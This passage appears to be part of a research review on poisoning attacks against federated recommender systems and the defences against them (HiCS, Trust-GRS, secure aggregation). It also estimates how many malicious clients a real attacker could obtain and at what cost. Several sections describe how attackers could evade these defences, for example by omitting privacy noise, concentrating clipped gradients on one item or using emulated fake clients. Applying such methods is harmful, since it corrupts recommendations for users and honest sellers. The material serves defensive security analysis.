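| Limit on each client only | 10%; 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With the memory bank | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HiCS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The memory bank stopped the smallest attack, probably because the target's total was too small for the server to select the target early on. Only the final limit on each item's total stopped the larger attacks.

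HiCS didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on MovieLens and improved it on Amazon, where Yuan and colleagues think it reduced overfitting. Item-by-item versions of Krum and the median reduced accuracy in every test, and the trimmed mean did so on Amazon. But HiCS also holds honest updates for unpopular items in the bank, so the model may take longer to learn about a new product that people really like, and measures of overall accuracy might not show this delay.

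These are the strongest results for any defence on a federated graph recommender, although Fed-LightGCN uses only the ratings on each phone. In FedGNN, a false neighbour can change predictions without changing any item, and HiCS would not block it. HiCS also leaves the shared scoring network unprotected, on the assumption that honest clients will outweigh malicious ones there.

Yuan and colleagues also tested HiCS against fake accounts that entered random ratings. The target's exposure was zero with and without HiCS, so this test can't show whether HiCS stops false ratings.

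### Changing what honest phones train on

The defence in *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* runs on honest users' phones. It targets both versions of the PIECK attack. One version makes the target item resemble popular items, and the other uses popular items as stand-ins for users.

Each honest phone first identifies popular items as the attacker does, from how much their embeddings change. It then trains with the loss

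*L*′ = *L* − *βR*₁ − *γR*₂

where *L* is the usual loss and *β* and *γ* set the strength of the two additions. *R*₁ measures how similar the popular items' embeddings are to those of the unpopular items in the phone's training data. *R*₂ measures how far the popular items' embeddings are from the user's own. Because training reduces *L*′, it increases both quantities. Popular items become harder to tell from unpopular ones, and they become poorer stand-ins for users.

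The researchers compared this defence with six server rules on MovieLens-100K, with 5% of clients malicious. These are some of the results against the version of PIECK that uses popular items as stand-ins for users, with exposure and hit rates measured on top-ten lists.

| | Matrix factorisation: exposure | Hit rate | NCF: exposure | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.4% | 57.7% | 100% | 45.4% |
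| Size limit | 0.1% | 55.3% | 100% | 45.2% |
| Median | 0% | 54.9% | 100% | 44.1% |
| Krum | 0% | 51.3% | 100% | 44.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 48.5% | 55.9% | 100% | 45.7% |
| New defence | 0% | 55.9% | 0% | 43.7% |

The new defence lowered the hit rate by less than two percentage points on each model, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 943 users. It stopped A-hum on both models. Against the other version of PIECK, it reduced top-ten exposure on matrix factorisation from 87% to 1.25%, although the target still appeared in the top 20 for 7% of users.

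On NCF, only the new defence worked. On matrix factorisation, the median did nearly as well, even though the researchers argue that malicious updates for an unpopular item will outnumber honest ones. They probably didn't in this test, because each honest client trained on about 105 films its user had rated and an equal number of random others. An unrated film therefore had about a 7% chance of being in a given honest client's data, and malicious clients would have sent about 44% of the updates for that film. On Amazon Digital Music, the same calculation gives a malicious share of 98%, so the median would probably fail. The researchers report the comparison only for MovieLens-100K, saying that the other datasets showed similar trends.

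Their explanation of the two additions doesn't quite fit the results either. They designed *R*₂ to stop attackers from using popular items as users, but *R*₂ alone left exposure at 69%, while *R*₁ alone reduced it to zero with a larger loss of accuracy.

The researchers didn't test the defence on a graph recommender, where it might be weaker. *R*₂ pushes user embeddings away from those of popular items, but LightGCN builds each user's embedding from the items they have rated, many of which are popular.

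### Finding fake accounts by how quickly the model learns them

In *Trust-GRS*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to find the false ratings themselves in graph recommenders trained on a central server. They noticed that a model usually learns fake accounts faster than real ones, perhaps because fake accounts resemble each other. In one test, the 0.5% of the data with the lowest loss after five training passes was entirely fake, and the lowest 5% was 81% fake.

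Simply deleting the data with the lowest loss removed real ratings too and still left enough fake ones for the attack to work. Trust-GRS instead uses a small sample to work out which items the attacker is promoting:

1. It trains the model for five passes and selects the 0.5% of users with the lowest loss.
2. It builds a graph of these users and their items, and scores the items with a version of PageRank. Items that more of these users have rated get higher scores.
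3. It rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and treats them as the probability that an item is an attack target. Items outside the graph get 0. A user's probability of being fake is the average for the items they rated.
4. It retrains the model, multiplying each neighbour's contribution by 1 minus that neighbour's probability of being fake. In the main tests, it first rounded probabilities above 0.6 up to 1 and the rest down to 0.

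If most of the selected accounts rated the supplement, its probability might be 1, and it would then contribute nothing to anyone's embedding. The recommendations of someone who really liked it would no longer reflect that. A company could perhaps exploit this by creating obviously fake accounts that promote a competitor's product, causing Trust-GRS to discount the product's genuine ratings.

Mu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on three datasets, with fake users equal to 5% of real ones. Trust-GRS reduced the target items' top-50 hit rate to zero in every case. But most of the attacks had little effect on LightGCN even without a defence, with hit rates below 0.3% on MovieLens-1M and Douban and at most 1.3% on Epinions.

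The tests on four graph models that add contrastive learning are more convincing. Contrastive learning trains a model to recognise the same user or item across altered versions of the graph and to distinguish it from others. Two strong attacks reached hit rates of 1.8% to 9.5% on these models, and Trust-GRS again reduced these rates to zero. Trust-GRS also changes the contrastive part of the training so that fake accounts gain less from it.

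Without the threshold of 0.6, the three strongest attacks still had some effect on LightGCN with MovieLens-1M. Lowering the threshold made the defence treat more real items as fake, which reduced recommendation accuracy by up to 31% under one attack.

Smaller attacks could also be a problem. On MovieLens-1M, the selected 0.5% of users is about 30 people. If an attacker used only six accounts, at least 24 of those selected would be real users, and Trust-GRS might mistake a popular film they had all rated for the target. Mu and colleagues found that the loss on fake data fell more slowly when there was less fake data, so a small group of fake accounts would also be harder to spot.

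### Could Trust-GRS work without seeing ratings?

A federated server has neither the ratings nor the training losses that Trust-GRS uses. Phones could report their losses, but a modified app could report false ones. An unmodified app would report the true loss even for an account full of false ratings, so using reported losses might work against a seller who could log in to accounts but not modify the app.

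The server could then count the suspicious accounts that had rated each item, without knowing what the items were. In *GNN4FR* (2023), the server matches encrypted item IDs, much as FedGNN's matching server does, and uses them to build a graph of the whole service. *Lossless and Privacy-Preserving Graph Convolution Network for Federated Item Recommendation* (2024) also has the server build such a graph, but hides real ratings among virtual items, which would make the counts less reliable. PageRank needs only the connections in a graph, so either system could in principle run this part of Trust-GRS and tell phones which encrypted items to ignore.

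This would give up some privacy, since the server would learn which users had items in common and how well the model fitted each of them. It also wouldn't stop attacks such as Backdoor Mode, in which malicious clients never rate the target item. Nobody seems to have built a federated version.

A defence could also look for signs of an attack in the item embeddings, which a federated server usually has. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this for centrally trained models. Its method, SIM, reconstructs each item's embedding from the main patterns across all items and flags items with unusually large reconstruction errors. It then reduces the similarity between each flagged item and the users closest to it.

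A federated server could run the detection step, but it could run the suppression step only if it also held user embeddings. SIM was effective on Douban but much less so on Epinions, where data are sparse. For one attack and model, it reduced the targets' hit rate from 0.36% to zero on Douban, but only from 1.64% to 1.44% on Epinions. An attack that makes the target resemble popular items might also give it a normal-looking embedding.

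### What Garland verifies

*Garland* restores the links between users without relying on a trusted server. It claims "malicious security", but only against servers that break the protocol.

It uses a cryptographic technique called a secret-shared shuffle. In secret sharing, a client splits a number into pieces, called shares, that reveal nothing individually but add up to the original. For example, Cara's gradient for the supplement, (−3, −3), could become (4, −10) and (−7, 7). Servers can add up all the clients' shares to get the total without learning any one person's gradient. In a secret-shared shuffle, the servers jointly rearrange the clients' data so that no server knows the final order.

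Garland uses the shuffle to expand the phones' local graphs while hiding the items people rated and the relationships between users. A separate secret-sharing step combines the phones' training updates. The integrity checks cover both operations, so they should catch a server that breaks the rules while expanding a graph or adding up updates.

*Camel* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2024) describes a similar guarantee for general federated learning in more detail. Camel uses three servers and assumes that they don't collude and that at most one is malicious. The servers use authentication codes attached to the data to detect tampering, and training stops if they find any. These checks confirm that the servers shuffled, sampled, decompressed and added the clients' submissions correctly, but not that the clients submitted honest data.

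In the three-shopper graph, if Cara's rewritten app uploads (−72, 48) and the other two clients upload zero, the correct average is (−24, 16). A system that checks only the servers' arithmetic would verify this average and move the supplement to where the seller wants it.

A stronger system could also require each client to prove that it computed its gradient from a fixed set of ratings using the official program. Cara's app could then no longer submit (−72, 48), but it could still submit (−3, −3), the correct gradient for her false five-star rating, because the proof would not establish that the ratings are true.

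Proof that a client computed its update correctly would still help, because it would force the seller back to entering false ratings, which were far less effective than altered updates in most of the federated experiments. But false ratings did work on sparse data when the fake accounts also rated popular items, so correct computation wouldn't always be enough. The proof would also have to cover how the app chose the items it treated as dislikes, or a client could still run FedAttack.

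### Privacy can hide attackers too

HiCS needs access to each client's upload, but some federated recommenders are designed to prevent this. In *SecEmb* (Mai, Ding and colleagues, 2025), each client splits its update between two servers that don't collude. The servers can recover the total for each item, but not which items a client rated or what gradients it sent. This system can also greatly reduce upload size. For matrix factorisation on Yelp, each client uploaded about 0.5 MB per round, compared with 48 MB under the most efficient standard method.

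A server using SecEmb couldn't take the median of the clients' updates for an item, because it would see only their sum. It couldn't apply the first step of HiCS either, though it could still run the memory bank and the final limit on each item's total. Without the first step, a malicious client in the earlier example could raise the average to about 270 by uploading a gradient of length 100,000, so the final limit would still allow a huge change. Comparing each item's total with the median length of all the totals might solve this, but that variant is untested.

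Noise added for privacy can hide an attack. With the settings that Wu and colleagues chose for FedGNN, the noise that an honest client adds to an item's gradient typically has a length of about 4.5, while the clipped gradient can't be longer than 1.6. A malicious client could leave out the noise and send a false gradient of length 4.5. This update would look no larger than an honest one, but its signal would be almost three times as strong as any that an honest client could send. A server-side size limit low enough to shrink the false gradient would also shrink most honest updates.

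Clipping can limit what each attacker does without the server having to identify attackers. If the server clips each client's update to a maximum length of *ρ*, *m* malicious clients can contribute a total of at most *mρ*. This limit grows with the number of malicious clients, however, and clipping alone failed against PSMU in most of the tests.

The limit also restrains attackers less than it appears to, because it applies to the combined length of all a client's item gradients. An honest MovieLens-1M client in those tests trained on about 660 items. If its gradients were equal in length and their combined length was 1, each would have a length of about 0.04 (1/√660). A malicious client can use the whole limit on one target item, which gives it about 26 times as much influence on that item as the honest client has.

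Limiting each item's total update, as HiCS does in its last step, deals with this better and doesn't require the server to see individual updates. The PIECK paper's defence doesn't require that either, because it runs entirely on honest users' phones.

Some methods also let a server inspect updates without fully revealing them. Xu and colleagues point out that shuffling still allows robust aggregation, because the server sees individual noisy updates but not who sent them. The server couldn't use FoolsGold, however, which has to track each client over time. In *Enhancing Security and Privacy in Federated Learning using Update Digests* (2024), clients produce short summaries of their updates, which the server compares using secure computation. Neither method was designed for recommenders.

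### Attackers who know about the defence

Of these defences, only HiCS stopped a poisoning attack on a federated graph recommender without reducing accuracy on either dataset. None of the papers reports testing a defence against an attacker who had adapted their method to evade it.

| | Tested on a federated graph recommender? | What it needs to see | Tested against adapted attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
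| HiCS | Yes, Fed-LightGCN | Each client's item gradients | No |
| PIECK paper's defence | No, only matrix factorisation and NCF | The shared model and the phone's own data | No |
| Trust-GRS | No, only centrally trained graph models | All ratings and each user's training loss | No |
| Garland | Yes, but its checks are for dishonest servers | Secret shares of clients' data | Not designed to stop false ratings |

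An attacker facing HiCS would gain little from sending larger gradients but might do better by targeting more items. HiCS limits how far each item can move but not how many items an attacker can target, so malicious clients could push the supplement up while pushing its strongest competitors down. They could also attack the shared scoring network, which HiCS doesn't filter. The tests of HiCS used 10% malicious clients for PSMU, which poisons that network, but only 0.1% for A-hum.

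The PIECK paper's defence has a different weakness, because its code runs on every phone, including the attacker's. A malicious client running PSMU could include *R*₂ when it trains its invented user, which should bring that user's embedding closer to those that real users have under the defence. The researchers didn't test PSMU, with or without this change.

To avoid Trust-GRS, attackers would need to make their accounts harder for the model to learn. They could give each account a more varied history or use real people's existing accounts. Mu and colleagues suggest reducing the differences between real and fake data to build stronger attacks.

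## How many clients a real attacker could control

In tests of these attacks and defences, researchers choose what share of the clients is malicious. A real attacker would have to obtain those clients, either by taking over real users' devices or by registering fake accounts. The table converts some of the tested shares into numbers of clients:

| Experiment | Malicious share | Clients in the experiment | Same share of a million users |
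|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Mode on FeSoG, Ciao | 30% | about 2,200 | 300,000 |
| False ratings with popular fillers, Steam | 5% | about 190 | 50,000 |
| Promotion to one group, MovieLens-1M | 0.1% | 6 | 1,000 |
| PSMU on Fed-LightGCN, Amazon Digital Music | 0.02% | 4 | about 240 |

The last column assumes that an attacker needs to control the same share of clients in a larger service. That makes sense for a shared scoring network, which every client trains. But an attacker promoting a single item competes mainly with the clients that train on that item, and an obscure supplement may have only a few dozen buyers even on a very large service.

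### The case that attackers are too few to matter

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that research on poisoning federated learning had assumed far too many malicious clients. In earlier work on untargeted attacks, the attacker typically controlled 20% to 50% of 50 to 100 clients. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control about 250 million phones to have 25% of its clients.

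Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two kinds of attacker realistic, which correspond to the seller with log-ins and the seller with a rewritten app. They limit the first to 0.1% of clients and the second, who has to break into each device, to 0.01%. They based both limits on surveys and discussions with experts, not on measurements of real attacks.

The lower limit reflects the cost and difficulty of controlling devices. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, or pay for access to a network of infected devices. They would then have to avoid anti-malware checks and keep their code working as the app changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone with this much control could make money more directly, through bank fraud or ransomware.

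None of the successful attacks on federated graph recommenders stayed within these limits. PSMU controlled four clients on Amazon, or 0.024% of the total, which is more than twice the limit for altered updates. Random false ratings from 0.1% of users had no effect on Fed-LightGCN. On Ciao, the limits would allow seven accounts with false ratings and fewer than one running altered software.

*Back to the Drawing Board* trained classifiers on handwritten characters, small photographs and shopping records, with 1,000 to 34,000 clients. The server selected 25 or 50 clients per round and averaged their updates without filtering them. False data from 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Altered updates from 0.01% of clients lowered it by 10 points on the characters, 4 on the photographs and 9 on the shopping records. These figures come from the paper's introduction,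 but its results section gives losses on the characters of about 5 points from false data and 2 from altered updates.

A loss of 9 or 10 points is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of plain averaging as "highly robust". The evidence that simple defences work is stronger. When the server limited the size of updates or used a robust aggregation rule, accuracy fell by less than a point in most settings, even with 1% of clients malicious. The size limit worked about as well as the more complicated aggregation rules.

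Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that limiting how much data each client can contribute was an effective defence against false data. A similar limit on the interaction counts that FeSoG's clients report would stop a client from claiming thousands of ratings to gain weight in the average.

But the paper tested only untargeted attacks, and according to its appendix, simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even when untargeted label flipping has no effect. Promoting a supplement is a targeted attack, so the results are weak evidence that a recommender would resist it.

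### Fake clients are cheaper than hijacked phones

The paper also assumes that production systems already keep out fake accounts. Cao and Gong (2022) challenged this in *MPAF*. They accepted that hijacking millions of phones would cost too much, but pointed out that one computer can emulate many Android phones. The attacker controls the emulated phones completely and doesn't have to hide malware from a phone's owner. With 10% fake clients, the attack reduced accuracy on the shopping data by 32%, even though the server used a trimmed mean.

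*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) describes an attack in which fake clients push the model in the same direction in every round. This makes them more effective than in earlier attacks, where changes from different rounds partly cancelled out. The attack broke eight defences and needed only the shared model that the server sends to clients. Attacks that promote one item already have some of this consistency, because they try to raise the same item's score in every round.

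Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, estimated what the two kinds of client would cost. They assumed that access to an infected device costs $1 and that 1% of infected devices have the target app. An attacker would therefore have to buy 100 devices to get one real client, but could install the app on any device to create a fake one. At those prices, the head counts above would cost:

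| Malicious clients | Fake | Hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | $240 | $24,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 50,000 | $50,000 | $5 million |
| 300,000 | $300,000 | $30 million |

These costs are illustrative, not market prices. If a fifth of infected phones had a popular shopping app, a hijacked client would cost $5 instead of $100. Fake clients increase the total number of clients, so an attacker needs more fake clients than hijacked ones to reach a given share. Controlling 30% of Ciao's clients would take about 2,200 hijacked phones or 3,100 fake clients.

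Hijacked clients did more damage than fake ones in Mozaffari and colleagues' tests because they held real data. When the server combined client updates using a median and 20% of clients were malicious, hijacked clients reduced a ten-class image classifier's accuracy to 10.6%, about the same as guessing. Fake clients reduced it to 32.8%. But one hijacked client and 249 fake ones, trained on images generated from the hijacked client's data, reduced it to 13.3%.

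Someone attacking a recommender has less reason to hijack phones, because these attacks don't need real users' histories to compute an update. PSMU invents its users' histories, and FeSoG sends the table of user embeddings to every client it selects, including any fake ones. Real histories might still make a malicious client harder to detect.

The main obstacle to fake clients is verification. Mozaffari and colleagues judge that an attacker couldn't get large numbers of fake clients into Gboard or Apple's Siri, but might succeed with apps built on less secure third-party software. Google researchers Daly, Eichner and colleagues wrote in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) that checking which code a device is running was possible but difficult. They listed automatic checks between clients and servers as a goal for future systems.

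Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) think verification could expose fake clients, so in *XFED* they propose infecting phones with malware instead. They agree that coordinating 200,000 infected phones, or 20% of a million, would be impractical. In their attack, each phone computes its own malicious update without contacting the others. The method bypassed eight defences in tests on classifiers, but the large-scale infection is hypothetical. A recommender attack could work similarly, because the malware could carry the supplement's item ID and each phone could promote the supplement independently.

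These papers show that an attacker might avoid the cost of hijacking clients, but most still rely on large shares of malicious clients. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports success with 20% malicious clients, in tests with at most 200 clients in total. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested shares from 4% to 40%. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, that inconsistent test settings still make it hard to judge how relevant such results are to real systems.

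### What selecting clients at random changes

Malicious clients can do nothing until the server selects them. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a server picks 10 of its 100 clients each round, an attacker would need to control about 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round. When they re-tested published attacks under more realistic conditions, several lost their effect or visibly damaged the model, and results varied widely between datasets.

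Their second calculation is less convincing. They give the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds as 0.001%, but this is the chance that the server selects one particular client five times in a row. If the attacker had ten of the 100 clients, every one of the five rounds would include at least one of them about 13% of the time. An attacker who only wants to move one item also doesn't need four clients in the same round.

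Suppose a service has a million users and selects 5,000 per round, the upper end of what Shejwalkar and colleagues describe for production systems. An attacker within their limit for altered updates could control 100 clients, so a round would include 0.5 malicious clients on average. If the supplement has 20 honest raters, a round would include 0.1 of them on average. Random selection reduces both numbers by the same factor, so the attacker's clients still outnumber the honest raters five to one. Updates from other honest users would also counteract the attack when their phones happened to pick the supplement as a disliked item, so the real ratio would depend on how often that occurred.

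In this example, about 90% of rounds would include no honest client who had rated the supplement, so random selection protects the supplement's embedding much less than it protects weights that every client trains.

Random selection slows the attack because only about 39% of rounds would include at least one malicious client. The clipped FeSoG example, which needed roughly 450 steps, would take about 1,150 rounds even if the server averaged only over clients that had trained the item. If the server divided by all 5,000 clients in the round, each step would be far smaller.

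Daly and colleagues describe systems in which a phone can train only when it meets conditions such as being idle, charging and on an unmetered network. How often a hijacked phone can train therefore depends on its owner's habits, unless the malware can fake these conditions. An imitation phone could report that it is ready all day and might take part more often than an honest one. A server could limit how often each client participates, but an attacker could respond by registering more accounts.

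Cao and Gong point out that one hijacked client can do serious damage if the server selects it near the end of training, when honest clients have little time to repair the model. *Back to the Drawing Board* would have missed this damage because it measured an attack by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. That measure makes sense if the operator can return to an earlier version of the model, but the operator would first have to notice the problem, and ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal it.

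### Hiring people to rate products

A seller can get false ratings without fake phones or malware. *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, a survey by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), reports that companies can recruit people online to post fraudulent ratings for a small fee each. The survey describes such attacks as a daily problem for Amazon and eBay. It cites earlier research for this, some from 2004, so it is better evidence that the trade exists than of its current size.

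Hired raters would be particularly hard for a federated service to exclude. They can use their own accounts and phones, with the official app running correctly, so they would pass any check on the device or its software. The seller could also tell them to rate canes or bestsellers along with the supplement. But they can't choose the updates their phones send, which limits the attack.

Recruiting 0.1% of a million users would mean paying 1,000 people, which seems feasible for a company with a valuable product. The popular-filler attack on Steam needed 5%, which would be 50,000 people if the same share were needed on a service of that size. Targeting an obscure product with few honest raters might take far fewer people, but nobody has tested this on a large federated recommender.

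### Which services are at risk?

Few of the best-documented federated systems are recommenders. Daly and colleagues list Google's uses as next-word prediction, emoji suggestion, message replies, text selection and spoken-keyword detection. They also mention production systems at Apple and Meta. Emoji suggestion is the closest to a recommender, but it doesn't rank a shop's products, and the list includes no GNN.

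Mi and colleagues find that research on federated recommenders has focused on basic tasks and neglected more practical settings, which they say severely limits deployment. *Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026) describes one live system, which recommended titles from a catalogue of 8,807 to 22 participants over 53 days. A single dishonest participant would have been 4.5% of its clients.

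The sceptical case bases its limits on services with huge numbers of users, so it doesn't cover small ones. If a seller registered about 50 fake accounts on a new shopping app with 1,000 users, 5% of the app's clients would be malicious. Small services may also have less money to detect fake accounts.

A small service might not get much protection from its software either. Chen and colleagues' table of nine industry platforms for federated learning lists robust aggregation for only two, from IBM and Alibaba, and no security guarantee for the other seven.

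None of these accounts names a product that runs a GNN-based federated recommender or reports an attack on one. With so little evidence of deployment, the lack of reported attacks is almost no indication of how well such a system would resist them.
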